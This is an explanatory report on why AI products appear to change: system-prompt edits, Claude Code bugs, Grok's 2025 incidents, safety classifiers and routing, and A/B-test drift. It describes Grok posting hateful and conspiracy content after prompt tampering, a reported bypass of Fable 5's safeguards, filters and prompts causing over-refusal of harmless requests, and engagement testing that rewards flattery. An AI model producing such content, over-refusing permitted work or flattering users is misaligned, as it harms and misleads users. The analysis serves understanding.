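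A developer can also remove a fix from the prompt and later restore it. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 banned the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". According to Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Anthropic dropped the ban for Opus 4.7, presumably because the new model no longer tended to use those words. The later prompts for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 contain the ban again.

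Some of these repairs concern safety. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. It dealt with these problems largely by updating its apps' system prompt. Companies that build their own products on the same weights through the API don't get that prompt, so they have to write their own instructions.

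Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) shows how much a prompt can change while the model stays the same. It contains six versions, from 15 October 2025 to 9 November 2026, all for claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. In the first, Anthropic told Claude to respond normally to rude users and mention the thumbs-down button. Five weeks later, Anthropic added that Claude didn't have to apologize to such users and could insist on "kindness and dignity".

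A more consequential edit added a rule on medicine for children, which the January 2026 version lacks. Since 7 October 2026, Claude may give a child's dose only from the product's label, which it must find through a web search or get from the user. Without the label, it may not give any number, even one it remembers or could calculate from the child's weight, and must refer the parent to a pharmacist or doctor. Adults who ask about their own medicine still get the standard dose. A parent who got a figure from Haiku 4.5 in the spring could therefore get a referral in the autumn, even though the weights were the same.

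Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains a similar rule and explains that the right dose depends on the child's weight and the specific product, and that a small error can seriously harm an infant. Opus 5's rule exempts healthcare professionals who ask for their work. Haiku 4.5's rule has no such exemption, but it explicitly says that Claude should answer as it would for an adult if nobody has mentioned a child. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the smaller model may have needed the extra sentence to stop it from withholding doses from adults as well.

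The October version also extended Haiku 4.5's ban on information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to cover conventional weapons too. These texts document what Anthropic wanted the model to do, which isn't always what it does. But when a model starts refusing more requests under the same name, they can suggest an explanation that doesn't involve new weights.

Companies also add rules for reasons other than faults in the model. Fable 5.1's prompt forbids it to reproduce song lyrics, even if the user pastes them in line by line and says the song is their own. Willison points out that Anthropic added the rule within days of the news that two music publishers were suing it over lyrics in its training data. The timing suggests a connection, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed one.

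### Claude Code in spring 2026

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 came from one change to a setting, one fault in how the program handled old reasoning, and one edit to the system prompt. Anthropic gives these dates:

| Change | Began | Ended | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
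| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. They did not affect the API, so developers who used the same models through their own software had none of these problems.

**Reasoning effort.** Claude Code sends the model an effort level with each request. A higher level generally gives better results but takes more time and uses more of the customer's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so on 4 March it made medium the default.

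Anthropic announced this and gave its reasons in a dialog box inside the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting more thinking. Most users still stayed on medium effort. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

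A small average loss can be a large one for some users. Suppose nine tasks in ten are easy and the model solves all of them at either level, while its success rate on the hard ones falls from 60% to 40%. Its overall score falls from 96% to 94%, but a programmer who has only hard tasks loses a third of the successes. Anthropic gives no breakdown by difficulty, so this is only one possible reason why its test results differed from its customers' experience. The episode also shows that people can experience a change as decline even when it is announced. Someone who had dismissed the dialog or forgotten it would have noticed only that a model with the same name was giving worse answers.

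**Deleted reasoning.** A model has no memory between requests, so Claude Code sends the whole conversation with each one, including Claude's earlier reasoning, which lets Claude see why it made each edit. After a period of inactivity, the server discards its cached calculations for this text and has to repeat them for the next message, which then uses much more of the customer's allowance. In an extreme case, resuming a session of 900,000 tokens after an hour could use up a significant share of that allowance, according to a Claude Code team member quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

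Anthropic's remedy was meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning for the current step.

Suppose Claude had decided to leave an old function alone because another program depended on it. After the idle hour, the function was still in the code, but Claude no longer had its reason for keeping it. Claude might investigate the question again or delete the function. Users described this kind of behaviour as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

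Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some customers reported that their allowances ran out unusually fast. A server can reuse cached calculations only up to the first point where the text has changed, because each token's calculations depend on all the tokens before it. The program deleted reasoning at every turn, so the server had to recalculate everything after the deletion each time.

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic reduced this partly through training and partly through the system prompt. A new line in the prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It later found that the line, combined with other prompt changes, made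 the model worse at programming.

Anthropic doesn't explain why a word limit would make the model's code worse. A plausible reason is that the text the model writes between tool calls becomes part of its input, so notes on what it has found and what it plans to do next can guide its later steps. A 25-word limit leaves little room for such notes.

On 16 April, Anthropic also added a milder request for brevity to the prompt for its ordinary chat apps, asking Claude to keep responses "focused and concise" without setting a word limit. Anthropic withdrew the word limit in Claude Code after four days, but in November the chat prompt for Opus 5 still contained wording similar to the milder request.

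**Why it looked like general decline.** The first two changes were active together only from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three was active between 10 and 16 April. Even so, users had different experiences on any given day. A programmer who had chosen high effort and never paused for an hour avoided both of the early changes, while one who used the default setting and resumed yesterday's session in the morning was affected by both. Someone whose sessions recovered on 10 April could run into the length limit six days later and conclude that nothing had improved.

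InfoQ also describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort and lost reasoning could each cause these changes. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the audit shows that careful users could measure the decline from their own records.

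**Why Anthropic missed it.** Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but could not at first tell them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. Many employees were using versions of Claude Code other than the public one. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed the model's thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so it didn't show up even when engineers tried the public version. The faulty code had already passed several reviews by people and by software, and finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later had two models review that code, together with the other code they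 needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

### Testing a prompt line by line

Anthropic found the harm from the length limit by removing lines from the system prompt and retesting, a method known as ablation. It used a broader set of tests than it had before the release. On one of them, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 3% lower with the limit than without it, and Anthropic withdrew the line at once.

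With many lines and many tests, some drops of this size will appear by chance. A drop in two different models is less likely to be due to chance, but Anthropic doesn't say which test showed the drop or how many tasks it contained. If 3% means three percentage points, and removing the line changes the result on one task in ten, a tester needs almost 900 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

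Removing one line at a time can also miss effects that depend on several lines. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, the model may stay brief when either one is removed, so both will look harmless. Removing each line of a 50-line prompt in turn takes 50 tests, but removing every pair takes 1,225. Anthropic said the limit did damage "in combination with other prompt changes", which suggests that such interactions occur in practice.

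Most prompt edits probably change behaviour much less, as two months of harmless changes to the prompt in OpenAI's Codex suggest. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and applies edits written for one model only to that model.

Anthropic's account did not satisfy some customers. In the discussion that InfoQ quotes, one commenter suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money and was using speed as an excuse. Sending less text saves both time and computing power, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more to Anthropic. Another commenter objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results with one system prompt and then changed the prompt without telling users. This is a fair complaint, because a benchmark score depends on both the model and its prompt.

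InfoQ also reports that one user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic announced it had removed them. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", not the numerical limits that Anthropic withdrew, so both accounts may be true.

### Three incidents with Grok in 2025

The damage from the length limit was not obvious. Changes to the prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had much more visible effects, partly because Grok replies to people publicly on Musk's social network X.

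In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's publicly available prompt. It instructed the model to ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

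It is less clear whether Grok's answers fully recovered. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that they remained more guarded after xAI removed the line. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also using other means, such as further training. However, the day after xAI confirmed the reversal, Nolan published an article quoting an answer in which Grok plainly said Musk amplifies disinformation. If xAI did change something else, it may have done so later. Grok also draws on current posts and web pages, so its answers can shift when its sources do.

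The second incident began at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when somebody altered the prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to write about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to people who had asked about something else. When one user asked how often HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then turned to South Africa, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). Another user, who had asked about a picture of a dog, got a long answer about the killing of white farmers. When somebody asked Grok why it kept returning to the subject, it replied that its creators had instructed it to. A model can invent such explanations, but xAI's own statement supports this one insofar as the prompt did contain an added instruction.

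Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports that the replies had apparently stopped by the next day and that xAI explained them nearly two days after the change. The company blamed an "unauthorized modification" but did not name the person responsible. xAI said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and began publishing its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

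In the third and worst incident, on 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, spread stereotypes about Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped Grok's text replies that day. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI attributed the behaviour to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update put discarded instructions back into Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

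xAI's engineers also removed lines to see which ones were responsible, and they identified three. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply, and the third to answer like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The second line seems harmless, and in a friendly thread it would be. But Grok's input included the posts it was replying to, so in a thread full of hatred the same words asked for more hatred. Each such reply then became part of the thread for the next one. A company that tested the line only on ordinary posts could easily have missed this.

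Early news reports had blamed a different instruction. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and it deleted this line on the Tuesday of the outburst, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The timing fits xAI's explanation better, since the worst posts came after Monday night's update, not when the weekend's line first appeared. The two could still have acted together, and outsiders can't separate their effects because xAI published no figures from its experiments and removed both sets of instructions at about the same time.

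The public record of Grok's prompts was incomplete. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison looked for the line about offending people in the versions xAI had published since May and could not find it. xAI was updating that collection by hand, while the old instructions had entered the prompt through other code.

The incident continued to affect Grok after xAI removed the instructions. The new model, Grok 4, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found a viral joke about the outburst, and called itself "MechaHitler" again. When users asked for its opinion on a subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said about it. Willison (2025) noted on 15 July that xAI had responded by editing the prompt again and publishing it.

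## How do safety filters and routing between models change what users see?

A provider can also change which requests reach a model without changing the model or its prompt. A safety filter usually relies on a classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the provider blocks the text or sends the request to another model. A router picks a model for every request, for example based on how difficult the question looks.

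### Moving a threshold

Suppose an app receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones a day, and its filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. After a case of misuse, the provider lowers the threshold so that the filter also blocks less suspicious requests. The filter now wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, which raises the number of wrongful blocks from 1,000 to 5,000 a day.

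| | Harmless requests blocked per day | Harmful requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1,000 | 920 |
| Lower threshold | 5,000 | 970 |
| Better classifier | 1,000 | 990 |

The lower threshold blocks 50 more harmful requests a day, but it also blocks 4,000 more harmless ones. The harmless share of blocked requests rises from about half to more than four fifths. This may still be worthwhile if the 50 requests could help someone attack a power grid, but not if they could only produce rude jokes. A better classifier avoids the trade-off, but it requires new training data and testing, whereas adjusting the threshold only requires changing one number.

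Long tasks make the change more noticeable. If each of 100 requests in a programming session has an independent 0.1% chance of being blocked, about 10% of sessions will have at least one request blocked. If the chance per request is 0.5%, the share of sessions affected rises to 39%.

Real filters can have several stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a cybersecurity filter in which a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the main model's internal activity. If the probe flags a conversation, a language model trained as a classifier examines it, and the two results together determine whether to block. Most traffic therefore never needs the second, more compute-intensive check. If the probe flags 5% of harmless requests and the second stage blocks 2% of those, the filter blocks 0.1% of harmless requests overall. If the second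 stage blocks 10% instead, the overall rate is the 0.5% in the example.

### Routing by difficulty

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the name covered several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". People who reached their usage limit got a mini version of each model.

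Suppose a router chooses between a reasoning model that solves 90% of hard questions and a fast model that solves 60%. If it sends 70% of hard questions to the reasoning model, users get the right answer to 81% of hard questions. If that share drops to 50%, they get the right answer to 75%, although neither model has changed.

OpenAI intended the router to keep changing while in use, and trained it continuously on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. This should improve the router's choices over time, but user preferences can also favour flattery, as they do when developers use them to train a language model. A router could learn to send people who want reassurance to whichever model gives more of it.

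Because of the usage limits, a heavy user might get the full model in the morning and the mini version in the afternoon, and conclude that ChatGPT gets worse when the servers are busy.

According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router malfunctioned when GPT-5 launched, and OpenAI unexpectedly withdrew earlier models from ChatGPT, which caused trouble for many users. Users who suspected GPT-5 was worse could therefore no longer ask an older model the same question in the app.

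OpenAI had disclosed that the router existed, what it considered and what it learned from, but users couldn't work out from this general description which model had answered a particular message. Anyone testing "GPT-5" in ChatGPT was therefore testing a mixture of models, and the proportions could change within a month.

### Routing by topic

A provider can also route a request based on its subject, regardless of how difficult the request is. OpenAI has done this with sensitive conversations in ChatGPT, and Anthropic does something similar with requests that might help attackers.

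On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations, with some filters switched off. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the use of one model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened.

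These fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that Anthropic had good reason to redirect, so wrongful blocks affected a smaller share. The rate also varied widely between users. Anthropic had set the biology filter to catch almost everything in the field, so it could redirect a biologist's requests constantly without ever affecting an accountant.

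Many of the wrongful blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks to reduce the risk of missing a dangerous one. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model.

### How the filters changed in 2026

Anthropic revised these filters three times in the three months after the launch.

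| Available from | Change | Effect that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | Harmless coding and debugging requests flagged more often |
| 6 August | Biology classifier retrained | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | New cybersecurity filter and looser rules, with Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |

The US government prompted the first revision on 12 June, when it placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it took the models offline for everyone. Over the next two weeks it trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

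The stricter filter may not have prevented much harm, because in Anthropic's tests several weaker models could already do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It is also unclear how much the filter hindered ordinary programmers, because Anthropic gave no figure.

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) recalls that people insisted in July that Fable 5 had come back "dumber". An outside benchmark group reran its tests and concluded that the weights were unchanged, but that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had announced the new classifier and its downside for harmless coding requests the day before the model returned.

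By contrast, the August revision let more harmless requests reach Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In July, an Opus model would probably have answered a user who asked Fable 5 to interpret a blood test. By the end of August, that request was much more likely to reach Fable 5 itself. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

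Even those users could see a change, because Anthropic also replaced the fallback model. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged biology requests at launch, but the newer Opus 5 had taken over by August. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company updated its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's services to follow. For a time, the same question to the same named model could therefore get a different answer depending on the platform.

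Part of the 60% figure from September comes from a change in the rules, and only the rest from a filter that makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the model may now look for weaknesses in a program's source code, which Fable 5's filter had blocked on purpose. In a sample of sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

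These reductions are all relative, so they don't show how often harmless requests are still blocked. An 85% cut could mean going from 20 in 1,000 to 3, or from 2 in 1,000 to 0.3. The cybersecurity filter may make the most mistakes, judging by Anthropic's billing rules. The company doesn't charge for requests that this filter blocks before any answer, but it does charge for those that the biology, distillation and AI-development filters block at the same point, and it says wrongful blocks are rarest with those three.

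With its production filters off, Fable 5.1 seldom refuses harmless requests. It declined none of the sensitive but harmless requests in Anthropic's test when it had no system prompt, and 0.34% with the Claude app's system prompt. The requests covered 16 policy areas, not just the subjects of the strictest filters, so the test is only a rough guide to how the model handles those subjects. Still, if a programmer or biologist finds Fable 5.1 overcautious, the cause is probably a filter rather than a change in the model's own judgement.

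According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable and Mythos again share the same underlying model in the next release, with strong cybersecurity and biology filters on Fable.

### The same weights with and without filters

Fable and Mythos share their weights, so comparing them shows how the filters affect performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of long programming and scientific tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In a footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where "earlier, less precise" cybersecurity filters intervened. The 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics chips, and paddo sees no cybersecurity among them.

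The gap is only about three tasks. With a standard error of about two points for each score, two independent runs of identical systems would differ by this much about 7% of the time. So the scores are weaker evidence than paddo suggests, and Anthropic's explanation matters more because the company could see where its filters had been triggered. The footnote also implies that customers got a more precise filter than the one in the test, so they may have lost less performance.

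The result of such a comparison also depends on how the tester scores a task when a filter intervenes. On Terminal-Bench, the fallback model finished the task and could still earn the point. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever a filter intervened.

A safety filter meant to make a service stricter can send a request to a fallback model that answers it, even though the main model would have refused. This can make the system slightly less safe by some measures. Anthropic ran an audit in which one model played the user in hundreds of simulated conversations and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Fable 5.1 with its filters and fallbacks did slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. However, the audit largely measured willingness to help, not how much damage the help could do,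 and an older model can give less dangerous help.

### Should users know which model answered?

The Claude apps now show a notice when the model has switched and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Anyone who misses the notice may find Claude less capable for hours after a single flagged message. The filters also check files, search results and saved memories, so text the user didn't write can trigger the switch.

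Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves. Without it, a flagged request ends with a code that gives the reason for stopping. If the developer's app ignores this code, its users may see an empty or broken answer with no explanation.

Fable 5 also launched with limits that users could not see. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model's system card described measures to make it less helpful for developing advanced language models. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or fine-tuning a small set of weights. Users were not notified or switched to another model. AI researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy, as Fortune (2026) reported the next day. According to Anthropic's current help page, some tasks in this field, such as designing AI chips, visibly fall back to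 Opus 5.

The practical objection to hidden limits is that a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable, gave a poor answer by chance or was deliberately weakened, and may draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. Labelling the answers with the model's name would not have helped, because Fable 5 did write them. The provider could also have tightened or extended such limits later, and users would have seen only an unexplained decline in quality.

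Developers have good reasons to keep control of their filters. They must be able to respond to misuse within days, without waiting for customers to agree. Anthropic also argues that using a crude biology filter instead of a precise one allowed it to release Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months. Publishing exact thresholds would also make them easier to evade.

A company can do all of this and still tell users which model answered. An attacker can learn from such a notice that a filter has reacted, but Anthropic accepts that risk for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the subjects where it fears misuse most. It is hard to see why the same notice would be too dangerous for requests for help with training a language model.

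## How do A/B tests and staged rollouts turn small changes into a trend?

Providers often try a new prompt, filter or set of weights on some of their users before giving it to everyone. During a trial, people using the same product on the same day get different versions of it. A long series of trials can also change a model's behaviour a lot, even if each trial found almost no difference.

### From random assignment to release

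In an A/B test, software randomly assigns some users to the current configuration and others to a changed one. Random assignment should make the groups alike in every other way, so a large enough difference between their results can be attributed to the change. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in unusual detail. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, and Microsoft wanted to replace two of the models behind it with one new model. For each test, it randomly picked a small share of the users of its VS Code editor and split them equally between the old and new versions. Most tests ran for at least a week. The team decided in advance which results it hoped to improve. It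 also chose guardrails, which are measures that must not get significantly worse, such as the number of accepted suggestions.

When the team changed only the model, suggestions appeared 10.8% sooner, but users dismissed 12.2% more of them, and the amount of suggested code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13.3%. The team then kept the same weights and changed the editor software, for instance to stop ignored suggestions from coming back in another form. Dismissals were 10.1% lower than with the old models, though this may partly be luck, because the team looked at 12 measures without correcting for their number. The loss of retained code shrank to 3.3%, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, and Microsoft released this version.

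The guardrail had held, but the true effect on retained code could plausibly be anything from an 8.9% loss to a 2.4% gain. Gong and colleagues stress that a non-significant result doesn't show that two versions are equally good. They also looked at how wide these ranges were and tried each version by hand before deciding.

### Why users' reports conflict

If a company runs 20 independent tests at once and gives each changed version to 5% of users, about 64% of users have at least one change, and two randomly chosen users have the same configuration only 14% of the time. If one of the changes makes answers shorter, the 5% of users who receive it may complain online. Most people who try to reproduce the problem will find nothing wrong, though both groups are accurately describing the version they have. Overlapping tests can also mislead the company's engineers, as when two unrelated experiments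 made a fault in Claude Code harder to find.

A test can also cause a temporary change. During an internal trial of the new Copilot model, Microsoft asked about 200 heavy users in the test group whether the suggestions had got better or worse. Of the 25 who replied, 22 had noticed no difference and three saw an improvement. One of the three said the tool had got better at handling dialects of the database language SQL, but later went back to its old behaviour. These users knew they were in an experiment, but a customer who didn't know would have had no explanation for either change. Such a trial causes drift only if the provider keeps the new version afterwards.

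### How one step looks gradual

After a successful test, a provider often releases the new version in stages. If the new version scores 3 points out of 100 lower on some quality that the test didn't measure, and the provider extends it to more users each week, the average score across all users falls a little each week.

| Week | Users with the new version | Loss for each of them | Average loss over all users |
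|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 points | 0.15 points |
| 2 | 20% | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 50% | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| 4 | 100% | 3 points | 3 points |

Average quality falls gradually over a month, but each user sees the full 3-point drop on a single day. Because that day differs from user to user, people complaining in a forum would date the start of the decline to different points in the month, and many of those dates would not match any announcement.

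### Ten losses too small to detect

A gradual decline can also be real. Suppose a provider makes ten releases, each half a point worse than the last, and its test can detect only drops of 2 points or more. If the provider compares each release only with the one before it, all ten pass, even though the total drop is 5 points.

| Release | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the original |
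|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| 7 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −5.0 |

A comparison with the original would have raised the alarm at the fourth release.

Real tests have no sharp limit of this kind. A test that detects a 2-point drop four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, will flag a half-point drop about one time in ten. All ten releases would then pass about a third of the time. Even if the provider catches and cancels one, the other nine still add up to a 4.5-point drop.

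Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep, in which each new drug is slightly worse than the one it replaces. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating. They measured the share of sick people whom the software detects and the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measures swapped roles at the next update, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points.

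The approval rule was stricter than a typical A/B test. The maker had to show that neither measure had fallen by more than 5 points and that at least one had improved. Even so, when the maker compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended up well below their starting point. Comparing each update with every previously approved version limited the decline. But in another simulation, where every proposed update was a large improvement, one of the stricter policies ended up about 4 points behind the simple one.

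Companies that publish their tests of language models often compare each version only with its predecessor. Microsoft unified Copilot's models in two phases, tested the second phase against the result of the first, and never compared the final version with the original. Similarly, a rollback can leave part of a decline in place, because the previous release may already contain it. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was itself too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

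### Changes that cancel and changes that add up

If releases were as likely to help as to harm, ten losses in a row would be very unlikely. If each release moved quality up or down by half a point at random, the changes would partly cancel, and the total change after ten releases would have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

Selection upsets this balance. Suppose the worse version wins 60% of the tests because users like something about it, such as flattery. After *n* releases,

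$$\text{expected loss} = 0.5 \times (0.6 - 0.4) \times n = 0.1n \qquad \text{random scatter} \approx 0.5\sqrt{n}$$

After ten releases, the expected loss is 1 point, which the scatter of 1.6 points easily hides. After 100 releases, the expected loss is 10 points, twice the scatter, which is by then about 5 points. A slight bias in which variants win can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and still determine how the model eventually behaves.

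The mental-health chatbot Ash is an example of how selected changes build up. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe eight rounds of edits to its system prompt. In each round, language models looked for weaknesses in recent conversations and wrote new prompts. The company, Slingshot AI, tested one to three of these on users for about 48 hours and kept the one that most increased the share of users who came back the next day. Seven rounds produced a winner, but only two of the gains were statistically clear on their own.

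Multiplying the seven measured gains gives an increase of 29.4%. This is too high, because the prompt with the largest measured gain usually owes part of that gain to chance. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimate a total gain of 13.2%, or about 1.8% per accepted prompt. The estimate depends on their statistical model, since they combined results from successive rounds instead of testing the last prompt against the first. Still, it suggests that changes too small to confirm individually can add up to a substantial one when a company always selects for the same thing.

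Losses on anything the company measures less precisely can add up in the same way. With enough users, a company can measure return visits very precisely. *SERM* (2026) reports that a live test of a model for ranking search results detected a 0.036% increase in the share of users who returned within 14 days. A provider that measures engagement this precisely, but has a 2-point limit for quality, could keep a change for its tiny gain in engagement and never notice that it lowered accuracy by half a point.

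Slingshot AI partly guards against this. Clinicians review the candidate prompts, and the company rejects any that do worse on separate tests of safety and sycophancy, no matter how many users those prompts bring back. The tests also have detection limits, so they catch large losses more reliably than small ones.

### What engagement experiments have measured

An early public example comes from Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) had the chatbot write several replies to each message and used a second model to pick the most engaging one, without changing the chatbot's weights. In the simplest version, the second model learned from past conversations, where a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back at all. Conversations became up to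 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%.

Chai first tested each version for about twelve hours. Only versions that lengthened conversations more than the previous best went on to a 30-day test of whether people returned. Chai would therefore have dropped a version that people used for less time on the first day, even if they would have come back to it more often.

Meta later applied repeated selection to the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers eight versions released between August 2024 and April 2025. Meta tested each for seven days against the version then in use, and seven of the eight increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users did with them.

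Over all 15 versions, including seven from before the launch, the share of the characters' answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share containing emojis more than tripled. Needless refusals of real users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5%. Selection for engagement can't explain all of this, because Meta deliberately trained the model to refuse less and cut back on emojis after they peaked in the eleventh and twelfth versions.

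Some abilities that mattered less for social chat got worse. The seventh version solved 50.5% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, while the Llama model it was based on solved 68.0%. Most benchmark scores were fairly stable from the second version to the seventh, so much of this loss probably happened at the start rather than through many small steps.

OpenAI's ill-fated GPT-4o update had also led to more return visits in its A/B test, and increasing them remained a goal afterwards. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 called for 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

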